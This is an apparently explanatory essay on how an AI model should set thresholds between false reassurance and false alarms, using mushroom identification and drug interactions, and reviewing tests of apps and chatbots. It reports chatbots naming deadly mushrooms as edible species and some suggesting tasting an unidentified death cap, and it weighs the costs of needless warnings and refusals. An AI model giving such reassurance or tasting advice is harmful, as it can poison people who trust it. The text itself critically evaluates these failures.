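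A limit also guards against being misled by high overall accuracy. *Neyman-Pearson Classification* describes a tumour detector that misses half of all malignant tumours and raises a false alarm for 1% of benign ones. If one tumour in 1,000 is malignant, the detector is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Weighing false reassurances against false alarms and setting a limit on false reassurances can lead to opposite choices when the base rate changes. Suppose an app has a lenient and a strict setting, and one false reassurance is as bad as 70,500 lost meals.

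| | Lenient setting | Strict setting | Warn about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death caps caught | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Edible mushrooms passed | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Loss per photograph if 1 in 100 is a death cap | 70.5 meals | 7.4 meals | 0.99 meals |
| Loss per photograph if 1 in 100,000 is a death cap | 0.12 meals | 0.41 meals | 1.00 meals |

With a 1% limit, the developer picks the strict setting in both places. If the developer instead weights the two kinds of error, they warn about everything where death caps are common and use the lenient setting where they are rare. The limit is too loose in the first place and too tight in the second because it doesn't depend on how often people photograph death caps.

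But that can also be an advantage. *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) points out that cost-based methods need both the costs and the base rate, and an assistant that receives photographs from all over the world may not know the base rate for any of them. A limit on misses still holds if death caps suddenly become ten times as common, as they did in California, provided the new ones look like those in the test. But people who hear "safe" need to know how much danger is left, and they can't work that out from the limit alone. A developer with a rough idea of the base rate could require an answer to pass both a cost-based test and the limit on misses.

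A classifier that meets the limit in training may not meet it in use. Huang simulated classifiers that were tuned to catch exactly 95% of the priority cases in a sample. On new cases they caught fewer than 95% on average, because the tuning had picked whichever combination of measurements happened to suit that sample. Huang corrects the cutoff so that the classifier meets the target either on average or with high probability. The high-probability version is better for deadly mistakes, because a developer releases one system and can't average its failures with the successes of others. By the rule of three, a developer could meet a 1% limit with high probability by setting the cutoff so that the app catches all of about 300 death caps kept out of training.

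### What irreversibility adds

The permanence of death is a reason to wait, but not a reason to raise the ratio further. That permanence is already part of what people pay to avoid, so raising the ratio again would count it twice.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked this out in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost–benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that could be cleared for farming. If the owner waits, keeping the forest turns out to be worth either 320 or 60, depending on what scientists find in it, and clearing it after the wait is worth 140. The owner can then keep the forest if it is worth 320 and clear it if it is worth 60, a choice that clearing it now would remove. Waiting brings this gain only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn something in the meantime.

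A forager may be in the same position. Suppose the chance of a death cap is 0.5% and the ratio is only 100 to 1, so that "safe" is a better answer than "dangerous". Eating the mushroom now is worth about 0.5 of a meal on average, after subtracting the expected harm. If a mycologist can reliably identify it tomorrow, and the delay is as bad as losing a tenth of a meal, waiting is worth about 0.9. The assistant should therefore suggest putting the mushroom in the fridge. If no mycologist is within reach, waiting would spoil the mushroom without adding evidence, so the forager has to decide on the present evidence.

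Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, emphasise that Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible steps are always wrong. They also discuss cases where acting is the only way to learn. An oil company may have to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is any oil, which strengthens the case for drilling a little. Some foragers apply similar reasoning when they taste a small piece of an unfamiliar mushroom and wait to see what happens. But death cap poisoning has a long symptom-free stage, so feeling well that evening does not show that the mushroom is safe.

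### Cheap alarms and expensive ones

In *The smoke detector principle*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) uses smoke detectors to explain why bodies so often overreact. He considers someone who hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and being caught is as bad as losing 10,000, so running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, running is sensible even though 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary.

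Nesse divides the calories spent running by the calories lost if the lion catches the runner. The formula for the reassurance threshold gives the same 1% if we reduce the loss from being caught by the 100 calories that running would have used anyway. His version is easier to use when a warning does some harm whether or not the danger is real.

The principle applies when responding causes little inconvenience, the danger is uncertain and failing to respond could be disastrous. The simple formula also assumes that responding gives complete protection. "Don't eat it" meets all these conditions if the forager has other food and listens. If only half the people who hear a warning obey it but all are inconvenienced, the warning has to prevent twice as much harm to be worthwhile, so the 1% in the lion example becomes 2%. Better evidence reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe, so the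 principle doesn't justify warning someone when one more question would settle the matter.

The precautionary principle goes further and recommends protection before anyone has proved a danger. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 is stronger and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. An assistant that followed the Wingspread version would call a mushroom dangerous until someone proved it safe.

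Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version of the principle but calls the strong one "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Slow drug approval protects patients from untested medicines but also denies them medicines that would have helped. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make local supplies so expensive that people dig their own wells, where the water may be worse.

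Sunstein also explains why the strong principle seems to work. People notice the danger in front of them and overlook the dangers the precaution creates. They also dislike small chances of large losses. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average. That preference is a fair reason to make the threshold somewhat stricter, but it doesn't help in choosing between two options that could both end in disaster.

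Sunstein's objection has little force for an uneaten mushroom. A well-fed person who throws it away faces no comparable danger, so even the strong precautionary principle gives clear guidance. It no longer does when following the cautious answer would also put someone in danger.

### When the cautious answer is dangerous

The anticoagulant apixaban prevents blood clots that can cause strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. It also makes bleeding more likely, and some painkillers add to that risk. A patient who asks an assistant about a painkiller and reads that the combination "can cause fatal bleeding" may stop taking both drugs. But apixaban's US label carries a prominent warning that stopping it early raises the risk of clots.

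Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 patients ask about a painkiller that may or may not be dangerous with the drug. If it is dangerous, 20 of them will bleed seriously unless the assistant warns them. But a frightening warning leads 500 patients to stop the anticoagulant, which causes two of them to have a stroke. If a stroke and a serious bleed are equally bad, Nesse's formula justifies that warning only when the chance that the painkiller is dangerous exceeds 2/20, or 10%. The ratio between the harms of the two errors has fallen from tens of thousands to about nine.

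The assistant can improve on this by rewording the warning to deal with each drug separately: "Don't take the painkiller yet, keep taking your apixaban as prescribed, and ring your pharmacist today." If that wording reduced the number of people who stop taking apixaban from 500 to 50, the warning would be worth giving at a 1% chance of danger.

Suppose someone wants to replace a light fitting and says they will do it whatever the assistant advises. Suppose also that one in 1,000 people who try this without instructions gets a serious shock, and that proper instructions, including how to switch off the circuit and check that it is off, reduce this to one in 5,000. If the person really will go ahead, refusing to help multiplies their risk by five.

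Instructions also encourage people who would otherwise have called an electrician. By the same figures, refusal is safer only when fewer than one in five would go ahead without help, assuming that everyone who receives instructions does the job and that hiring an electrician carries no risk to the asker. The assistant can't verify anyone's intentions, but a person who exaggerates how determined they are mainly puts themselves at risk. For work inside a main electrical panel, where instructions might reduce the danger only slightly, refusal could be safer even if most people would go ahead without help. The assistant should then explain why the job needs an electrician, to give the person a reason to stop.

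Waiting for an identification preserves a forager's options before they eat a mushroom, but once they have eaten it, waiting reduces those options. The OECD chapter describes a similar reversal in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the damage that builds up during a delay can't be undone either.

Suppose delay would raise a poisoned person's chance of dying by five percentage points, a loss of $705,000 at Kearsley's central value. Half an hour on the phone to a poison centre costs about $10 of the caller's time, at the $20.27 an hour that Kearsley gives for unpaid activities. The call is worth making if the chance of a deadly species is above 0.0014%. A hospital visit that costs $3,000 in time and fees is worth making if the chance is above about 0.4%. An assistant that can't tell those two probabilities apart should still send the person to the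 phone at once, and the poison centre can decide about the hospital.

### The right to take a risk

Adults climb mountains and ride motorcycles without being asked to justify the risk using the official value of a life. Suppose a forager's meal of wild mushrooms carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a potentially deadly mistake, and 10% of those mistakes are fatal. At the official value, that risk is equivalent to a loss of $141 per meal. Some people would think a good day in the woods was worth that. An assistant that assumes the meal is worth $20 to everyone is imposing its developer's tastes on them.

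The best reply is that false reassurance takes away a person's choice. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain and the man is a competent adult, Mill thinks the passer-by should only warn him and let him decide. A person who eats a mushroom because an assistant called it safe has not agreed to any risk, because they thought there was none.

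Autonomy is therefore a good reason to answer the forager's question, but it only weakly supports calling the mushroom safe. It supports telling the forager which features match a death cap, what the photograph can't show and how bad the poisoning is. It would also support giving a probability if the assistant's probabilities were reliable enough to base a decision on. The forager's willingness to take a risk doesn't justify serving the mushroom to other people, especially children.

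### Many small losses

At $20 a meal, 705,000 lost meals are worth as much as one statistical life. A disclaimer that takes five seconds to read and appears a billion times uses up 1.4 million hours, which at Kearsley's rate are worth about $28 million, or two statistical lives. A developer who adds a needless warning to every answer may be doing serious harm overall, even though each user's share is too small to notice.

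Many philosophers deny that small losses add up in this way. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks he should be rescued immediately, however many people are watching. Similarly, perhaps no number of wasted mushrooms could justify letting someone die.

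The comparison is weaker than it looks because the technician is already in agony and the viewers are in no danger. When a developer chooses a policy for mushroom questions, nobody knows which user will photograph the death cap. Every forager faces a small chance of being poisoned and a much larger chance of losing a meal, and may reasonably prefer a policy that accepts that small risk. This argument for leniency fails if the two losses fall on different people. Experienced foragers might gain most of the meals from a lenient policy, while newcomers who can't recognise a death cap suffer most of the poisonings.

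Having millions of users doesn't by itself change the threshold either, because it multiplies wasted meals and poisonings equally, so the ratio stays the same. But better evidence becomes more valuable as the number of users grows. A follow-up question that saves a quarter of a meal per person is hardly worth a developer's attention for 100 foragers, but for a million it saves 250,000 meals, worth $5 million.

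## Tests with photographs of plants and mushrooms

The imaginary app in the earlier calculations called 17% of death caps edible. Researchers have tried to measure the real rate by showing apps and chatbots photographs of plants and mushrooms that experts had identified. Most of these tests measure how often the software gives the right species name, but a forager needs to know how often it gives a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one.

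The two figures can differ widely because the software works in two steps, described in 张 (2026), *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report from Chinese state television. The software first finds the species whose labelled pictures look most like the photograph, then looks up whether that species is poisonous. An error in the first step is harmless if the software confuses two edible species, but can be fatal if it identifies a poisonous species as an edible one.

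### Early tests of apps

Developers keep updating their apps, so the first published scores are now mainly of historical interest. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) compared three phone apps on pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to the poisons centre and botanic gardens in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers tested each app independently, and a mycologist confirmed the species.

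| App | All specimens named correctly | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The app with the best overall score was not the best at recognising death caps. But the ranking is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%. The paper also counts three false identifications of the death cap, two by Picture Mushroom and one by iNaturalist. These were probably other mushrooms that the apps labelled as death caps. They can't be all the death caps the apps missed, because iNaturalist alone missed most of them.

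The pictures in this test came from real enquiries, so they are more like what an assistant receives than photographs taken for an experiment. Gizmodo's *AI mushroom ID dangerous consumer advocates warn* later reported that the three apps were right about 50% of the time on average, but that was the best app's score, and the average was 40%. Gizmodo adds that the apps sometimes mistook toxic mushrooms for edible ones, and how often they did so matters more than their average accuracy.

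The apps had similar trouble with toxic plants. Otter, Mayer and Tomaszewski (2021) tested PictureThis, PlantSnap and Pl@ntNet on 17 common toxic plants in *Swipe Right*. Campbell, Peacock and Bacon (2023) report in *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* that Pl@ntNet recognised eight of them and PlantSnap only one. When researchers tested four apps on plants that graduate-level botanists had identified, PictureThis named 94% of the species correctly and PlantSnap 34%. For five of the 11 potentially toxic species in that test, at least one app named an edible plant.

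Campbell and colleagues ran a larger test in Ireland, with six apps and 38 species of wild plant. They took the photographs outdoors on an ordinary smartphone, against natural backgrounds. Pl@ntNet was the most accurate, and its first suggestion was correct for 88% of flowers and 80% of leaves. Google Lens scored 68% for flowers and 55% for leaves. But an earlier test that they cite had put Google Lens at 93% and Pl@ntNet at 55%. *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* compared Pl@ntNet with iNaturalist and could not establish which was more accurate.

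Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, reviewed 14 tests of plant apps and found reported accuracies from 44% to 98.8%, averaging 73.5%. Scores vary this much because the tests used different photographs and marking rules as well as different apps.

The accuracy of the app Flora Incognita depends heavily on the photographs. In a test described in Botany One's *Plant ID apps can match expert botanists at species recognition* (2024), 819 of its 842 identifications (97%) were definitely right and eight were definitely wrong. When Wanigasinghe and colleagues tested it in Alberta, it identified 79% of photographs correctly. It was built around the plants of central Europe, and its developers had not trained it on seven of the species common in Alberta. The first test was also marked more generously. Three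 experts rechecked only the cases where the app's answer differed from the original label, and they could decide in the app's favour. If the app's answer and the label were both wrong but matched, the answer would have counted as correct.

Mushroom identification tools still performed poorly in 2026. A paper in npj Science of Food reported tests of 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. One result identified a mushroom as an apple. That error would lower a tool's accuracy score but would be unlikely to poison anyone, because a forager could see it was absurd. A wrong answer that names a plausible edible mushroom is far more dangerous.

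### Harmless and lethal mistakes

In September 2026 the company Quesma published a test of chatbots, along with the code, the list of photographs and every model's answers. Quesma took the pictures from FungiTastic, a collection of 615,000 photographs of about 2,800 species. Czech computer-vision researchers built it from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science project in which experts verify the species names, some by DNA sequencing. Quesma chose 55 species from an official Polish list of mushrooms that can be sold and from Wikipedia's list of deadly ones. It used 20 photographs of most species, 1,040 in total.

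Each model was told to reply with only the Latin names of the five most likely species, which left no room for a warning or for "I can't tell". Among the models in popular chat services, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Quesma added in a follow-up, did best. It listed the right species first for 65% of the photographs and somewhere in its list for 85%. The figures were 54% and 73% for GPT-6 Astra, and 51% and 70% for Claude Fable 5.1.

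Quesma also looked at what the models called each species when they misidentified it. The table gives the results for eight of the 55 species. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers fall outside the four groups.

| Species in the photograph | Right species | Another species, edible | Another species, inedible | Another species, poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 17% | 11% | 15% |
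| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16% | 27% | 15% | 26% |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% | 14% | 35% |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | 7% | 3% |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29% | 48% | 10% | 3% |
| Parasol mushroom (edible) | 82% | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Of the species in the table, the models were among their least accurate at identifying the hornbeam bolete and among their more accurate at identifying the death cap. But 73% of the answers about the bolete confused it with another edible mushroom, often its close relative the brown birch bolete, and a cook who followed them would have come to no harm. The 17% of answers that gave a death cap the name of an edible species, such as the grisette or the ochre brittlegill, could each have led to a fatal meal. The models almost never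 recognised the fatal dapperling, yet about half of their answers still gave it a name that would stop someone from eating it.

The fool's funnel was the most dangerous subject in the table, because the models mistook it for something edible, such as the miller or the field mushroom, in almost half of their answers. For the imaginary app, which missed 17% of death caps, an "edible" verdict reduced the danger from 1% to 0.21%. If it missed 49%, as the models did with the fool's funnel, the danger would fall only to about 0.6%. How far an app's reassurance can be trusted therefore depends on which poisonous species grow nearby.

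The most accurate models in Quesma's first test, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave edible names to about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B gave edible names to more than a third. Even the 12% rate is about 15 times the limit in the earlier example, where an app had to miss fewer than 0.8% of death caps before its reassurance was acceptable at a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

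Confusing two poisonous species is harmless before anyone has eaten either one, but afterwards it could point a doctor towards the wrong toxin. The experts in 张's report advise poisoned people to take leftover mushrooms or clear photographs to the hospital so that doctors can identify the toxin. A test of identification after poisoning should also count a wrong poisonous species as an error, unless both species contain the same poison.

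The correct answer can be disputed. The yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) appears on both of Quesma's lists because people in some countries eat it, while people in others regard it as deadly after several deaths. A model that calls it edible is repeating a claim found in some field guides. When false reassurance is considered much worse than a false alarm, a developer should treat such a species as dangerous everywhere, since the loss to people who enjoy eating it is small by comparison.

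Twenty photographs of a species are also too few to show that a model is safe with it. If a model recognised the danger in all 20 pictures of death caps, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. FungiTastic is also public, so some of the models may have seen the photographs during training, which would make their scores higher than they would be on a forager's new pictures.

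### Answers that apps withhold

An app can avoid some mistakes by giving no name when the match is poor. Flora Incognita scores each match between 0 and 1. One of its researchers told Wanigasinghe and colleagues that the app makes no suggestion when the best score is below 0.2, and offers more than one when it is between 0.2 and 0.7. Chow devised this kind of rejection rule for smudged numerals.

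The scores also depend on how withheld answers are counted. In Alberta, 209 of the 5,291 photographs fell below the 0.2 limit, and Wanigasinghe and colleagues excluded them when calculating that Flora Incognita was right 79% of the time. Counting them as failures would have lowered the figure to about 76%. The 79% figure measures how often an answer shown on the screen is right, while the 76% figure measures how often someone who takes a photograph gets the right name.

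A forager, though, needs a limit on the chance that a mushroom is poisonous, not on the probability of the best match. Suppose an app gives one mushroom a 48% chance of being a saffron milkcap, a 47% chance of being a false saffron milkcap and a 5% chance of being some other edible species. It gives a second mushroom a 90% chance of being the miller, which is edible, and a 10% chance of being the fool's funnel, which is deadly. Under Flora Incognita's limits, the app would treat the first identification as uncertain and the second as confident. But the first mushroom is edible whichever species it is, while the second's 10% chance of being deadly is 1,000 times the reassurance threshold at 10,000 to 1.

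An app for foragers should instead add up the probabilities of all the dangerous species and compare the total with the reassurance threshold. If it produces only a ranked list, it could follow a cruder rule and warn whenever a deadly species appears in the top five. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash's two scores shows that the places after the first contain information. Warning on the top five would catch more death caps but also raise more false alarms. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, many apps reduce the ranked probabilities to a single name and don't show the user how uncertain it is.

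Tests that give credit only for the right species can make a cautious app look useless. Campbell and colleagues scored each app in two ways. The strict method gave credit only when the first suggestion was the right species. The lenient method gave up to eight points, with partial credit for the right genus or family and for right answers further down the list.

| App | Flowers, strict | Leaves, strict | Flowers, lenient (out of 8) |
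|---|---|---|---|
| Pl@ntNet | 88% | 80% | 7.75 |
| LeafSnap | 84% | 77% | 7.73 |
| Google Lens | 68% | 55% | 7.27 |
| Seek | 52% | 23% | 6.36 |
| PlantSnap | 36% | 17% | 6.41 |
| iNaturalist | 4% | 7% | 6.45 |

iNaturalist came last by a wide margin under the strict method because it often named a genus and went no further. Under the lenient method, it did about as well on flowers as Seek and PlantSnap. Its poor score on the Australian death caps could have a similar cause. If it answered "*Amanita*" without naming a species, a strict marker would record a failure, although the name of a genus with several deadly members is a good reason to leave a mushroom alone.

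Partial credit doesn't solve the problem, because it reflects how closely species are related. An app that mistakes a deadly death cap for an edible grisette gets credit for the right genus, since both are *Amanita*. A better marking scheme would start from what the user might do with the answer. Some researchers have begun to do this. The FungiCLEF competition, for example, penalises calling a poisonous mushroom edible more heavily than calling an edible one poisonous.

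A model can also score well on safety by often declining to answer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 made few dangerous errors in the forced test, but Quesma attributes this to how often it declined to guess. Declining to name a death cap is a good outcome for the person holding it, but a model that also declines to name most field mushrooms gives foragers hardly any information. A useful test therefore has to report both how often a model makes dangerous errors and how often it declines to answer.

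### What chatbots say when they can explain themselves

People rarely ask a chatbot for five Latin names, so Quesma ran a second test that let the models answer as they liked. Quesma showed each of nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked, "What mushroom is that?" Only one of the 3,240 answers named an edible species without any warning, when Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a deadly brown roll-rim as a shiitake. Quesma lists four other answers among the serious errors, although they included some caution. Claude Fable 5.1 gave two of them, about the chestnut dapperling, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the other two, about the yellow knight.

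The models were no better at recognising mushrooms when they were free to explain. For most, the share of right names was about the same as in the forced test, but it fell from 36% to 28% for Claude Opus 5, from 25% to 17% for Sonnet 5, and from 54% to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. (Astra's 54% is also its score on the full set of edible and poisonous species, so the harder subjects may explain part of its fall.) However, the wrong names now usually came with advice not to eat the mushroom.

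The same model can therefore be much more dangerous inside an app than in a chat window. If a developer asks it for a name and displays only the name, the user never sees the warning the model would have given in conversation. Quesma concludes that a developer who constrains a model this way is responsible for communicating the results safely.

The nine models made only one unqualified error in 3,240 answers. This result is impressive, but less reassuring than the total suggests, because all nine saw the same 360 photographs and their answers were not independent trials. Eight models made no such error, but by the rule of three, each could still make one in up to 0.8% of cases.

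The test also contained no edible mushrooms, so it couldn't detect false alarms. A program that replied "Don't eat this" to every picture would have passed without a mistake. The models had to name a mushroom, not say whether it was safe to eat. Someone who asks "Can I have this for dinner?" might get a different mix of verdicts and warnings.

Warnings can hide how badly the models misidentified a picture. Quesma reproduces eight answers to the photograph of the brown roll-rim. All eight named an edible mushroom, usually shiitake or the scaly sawgill, and seven added a warning. Shiitake normally grow on logs, and Gemini explained the apparent soil in the photograph by suggesting that dead wood was buried underneath. Chatbots from different companies can evidently make the same mistake, so a forager who asked a second one to check the first would probably have seen it repeated.

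The answers to a photograph of a fool's funnel were more varied. Of the eight that Quesma reproduces, three named the right species, four favoured an edible one but warned against eating it, and one said it couldn't identify the mushroom with confidence and listed what was missing, including the spore print, the base of the stem and the location. Telling someone "this looks like a snowy waxcap, but don't eat it" gives them the name of an edible mushroom and asks them to disregard it. Declining to identify the mushroom gives them less false reassurance.

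An assistant that is unsure can also ask for more evidence, such as another photograph, a spore print or a description of the habitat. Quesma counted how often each model asked when its guess was right and when it was wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other three, counting every answer without the right species as wrong.

| Model | Right species | Asked when right | Asked when wrong | Share wrong when it didn't ask |
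|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26% | 67% | 95% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 74% | 91% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34% | 51% | 87% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% | 14% |

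Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at naming mushrooms, but its wrong answers were the least likely to include a request for more evidence. Its answers without such a request were still more reliable than those of Claude Sonnet 5, which included one in 96% of its wrong answers. Sonnet 5 was wrong so often that the remaining 4% made up more than a fifth of its answers without a request.

Whenever GPT-6 Astra answered without asking for more evidence in this test, it was right, but it rarely did so. It asked for more evidence in 88% of the cases where its guess was right, so a request is only a weak sign that the guess is wrong. Asking this often isn't necessarily a fault. When false reassurance is much more harmful than a false alarm, an assistant should ask to see the base of the stem even if it is fairly sure of the species, provided that the reply could change its advice.

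### A dangerous way to ask for more evidence

Some models' answers called for evidence that a forager could get only by tasting the mushroom. Quesma's photograph of a death cap shows the top of its olive-brown cap but not the stem. Eight of the nine answers that Quesma reproduces misidentified the mushroom as a brittlegill, a group that includes several edible species. Four of those eight mentioned tasting it, and two described the test as taking a tiny nibble and then spitting it out. Gemini's answer listed the death cap as the first possibility and included a warning never to touch a wild mushroom to the mouth.

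Some mushroom pickers use taste to separate mild brittlegills from peppery ones. But the test is meant for someone who already knows that the mushroom is a brittlegill, and the models had got that wrong. A mild taste would have seemed to confirm the mistake. The person might also swallow some of the piece, or taste several mushrooms in an afternoon.

The Department of Health in Victoria says that no home test can tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and advises people not to handle wild mushrooms with bare hands. Leon Frey, a field mycologist and foraging guide in Britain, objected to advice in mushroom books that appeared to be AI-written. He says in Fortune's *AI written mushroom hunting guides sold on Amazon potentially deadly* (2023) that tasting should "absolutely not" be a method of identification.

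Quesma's scoring didn't record this as a separate error. Three of the four answers said clearly not to eat the mushroom on the basis of a photograph, and the fourth said the same about any identification from the picture, so all four counted as having a warning. A safety test should check what an assistant asks the user to do as well as the species it names. "Send me a picture of the stem base" and "nibble a piece and spit it out" are both requests for more evidence, but only the first is safe if the mushroom is a death cap.

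### What the photographs leave out

The features that separate a deadly mushroom from an edible one are often small or out of sight. Wang Shouxian, a mushroom researcher in 张's report, compares a deadly Chinese *Amanita* with the edible white termite mushroom. The *Amanita* has a ring around its stem and a sac at the base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and a long root connects it to an underground nest. A photograph of the cap alone shows none of this. Wang also describes a poisonous mushroom that looks very like an oyster mushroom but glows at night, which an ordinary daytime photograph would not show.

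For that reason, a group that records Californian fungi on iNaturalist asks for at least three photographs of each find: one of where it grows, one of the cap, and one of the stem and gills. Quesma gave the models only one. Even an expert might have failed with some of those pictures, so the results don't prove that chatbots would do badly with better evidence.

Extra photographs help less, however, when nobody chooses them carefully. Wanigasinghe and colleagues combined the scores from several photographs of each plant, taken from different angles, which raised accuracy by 6% for iNaturalist and 1.7% for Flora Incognita. For grasses and similar plants, photographs that showed flowers or other reproductive parts raised accuracy more, by 17.1% for iNaturalist and 8.9% for Flora Incognita. The earlier calculation, in which a second photograph saved a quarter of a meal per person, assumed that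 the photograph showed the base of the stem. A second picture of the cap might save almost nothing, so an assistant should ask for a photograph of the feature that would distinguish the dangerous species.

Testers can also make an app look better by choosing attractive specimens. In Alberta, Wanigasinghe and colleagues marked out 54 small plots and tested the apps on the plants in them, including many without flowers. Botanists surveying similar plots are usually right about 90–95% of the time, and neither app came close. Mushroom pickers can leave damaged specimens behind, but beginners don't know which features need to be intact. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, accuracy falls sharply when a mushroom is partly hidden by undergrowth, poorly lit, cleaned for cooking, or still a button.

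Rare species create another gap in the testing. Quesma used the same number of photographs for most of its 55 species, which is a sensible way to expose dangerous confusions but doesn't reflect how often people find each species in the woods. The test also omitted most of the 2,800 species in FungiTastic, including many that are neither good to eat nor deadly. An app's training usually includes few pictures of rare species. Sandra Saura, a conservation ecologist in Barcelona, makes this point about threatened plants in AlgorithmWatch's *Plant-identifying apps* and says that apps "almost never get them right". If a deadly mushroom is rare, the developer may have too few pictures to train the app on it or to measure how often the app misses it.

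When Quesma told the chatbots that a picture came from Denmark, their answers did not improve. Location should have helped, because it can rule out species that don't grow nearby, and the wrong names in the main test had included two North American species, the eastern destroying angel and the American slippery jack. The chatbots evidently failed to use the information. iNaturalist and Flora Incognita both combine the photograph with its location, and Flora Incognita also uses soil, land cover and the time of year.

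Smell and texture are harder to supply, and so is the kind of tree or dead wood a mushroom is growing on, unless the user can recognise it. Software could at least show which visible features led to its answer, so the forager could check them. *Attention-Enhanced Multi-Scale Feature-Wise Linear Modulation for Fine-Grained Poisonous Mushroom Image Recognition* observes that most research in the field has focused more on predictive performance than on whether a prediction rests on the features that matter.

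Despite these weaknesses, software may still recognise mushrooms better than the person using it. In Germany, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills* tested laypeople on 12 local species. On average, they named two correctly and were right about the edibility of 36%. Even the weaker apps in the Australian test named about a third of their specimens correctly, but those were different mushrooms, so the comparison is rough.

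But a beginner who doesn't recognise a mushroom has little reason to eat it until an app identifies it as an edible species. Suppose an app calls 17 of every 100 death caps edible, and everyone follows its advice. It prevents 83 poisonings among 100 confident foragers who would otherwise have eaten a death cap, but causes 17 among 100 cautious beginners who would have left the mushroom in the ground. An app with the same miss rate can therefore prevent deaths or cause them, depending on what its users would have done without it.

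## Tests of answers about drug combinations and urgent symptoms

A question about two medicines can contain everything needed to answer it, unlike a photograph of a mushroom, which often leaves out a feature needed to identify it, such as the base of the stem. This is because pharmacists have long looked up pairs of medicines in databases that grade how dangerous they are together. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those grades, and several have counted missed dangers and needless warnings separately.

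### How two tolerable drugs become dangerous together

Suppose a doctor prescribes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that combines sulfamethoxazole with trimethoprim, for a urinary infection in someone who takes spironolactone for heart failure. Spironolactone and trimethoprim both reduce how much potassium leaves the body in urine. Near the end of the kidney's tubules, cells take sodium back from the urine through channels and release potassium in exchange. Spironolactone blocks aldosterone, the hormone that increases the number of open channels, and trimethoprim blocks the channels themselves.

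Most people's kidneys still get rid of enough potassium with either drug alone, but with both, so much can build up in the blood that it disturbs the heartbeat or stops the heart. The person may feel nothing beforehand, although a blood test would show the rise. A false alarm about this pair would usually lead to a phone call and perhaps a different antibiotic, unless the person leaves the infection untreated.

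Pharmacologists call this a pharmacodynamic interaction, because both drugs act on the same process in the body. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of the other reaches the blood. For example, the epilepsy drug phenytoin speeds up the breakdown of the anticoagulant apixaban, which can leave too little apixaban to prevent a clot. A frightening warning about that pair could also lead someone to stop taking phenytoin and have a seizure.

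### What counts as a dangerous pair

Lexicomp, a commercial database that many hospitals use, grades drug interactions from A to X. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues, 2025) matched Lexicomp's grades with the terms in two other references, Micromedex and Stockley's Drug Interactions.

| Lexicomp grade | Meaning | Nearest terms in the other references |
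|---|---|---|
| A | No known interaction | None reported |
| B | No action needed | Minor |
| C | Monitor the treatment | Moderate |
| D | Consider changing the treatment | Major |
| X | Avoid the combination | Contraindicated |

Researchers usually count grades D and X as dangerous and the rest as safe. That makes sense in a hospital, where staff can monitor a patient taking a grade C combination, but less sense for someone who adds a supermarket painkiller to a prescription with nobody monitoring them. A model that calls a grade C pair safe without mentioning a blood test would pass, although its answer could falsely reassure someone.

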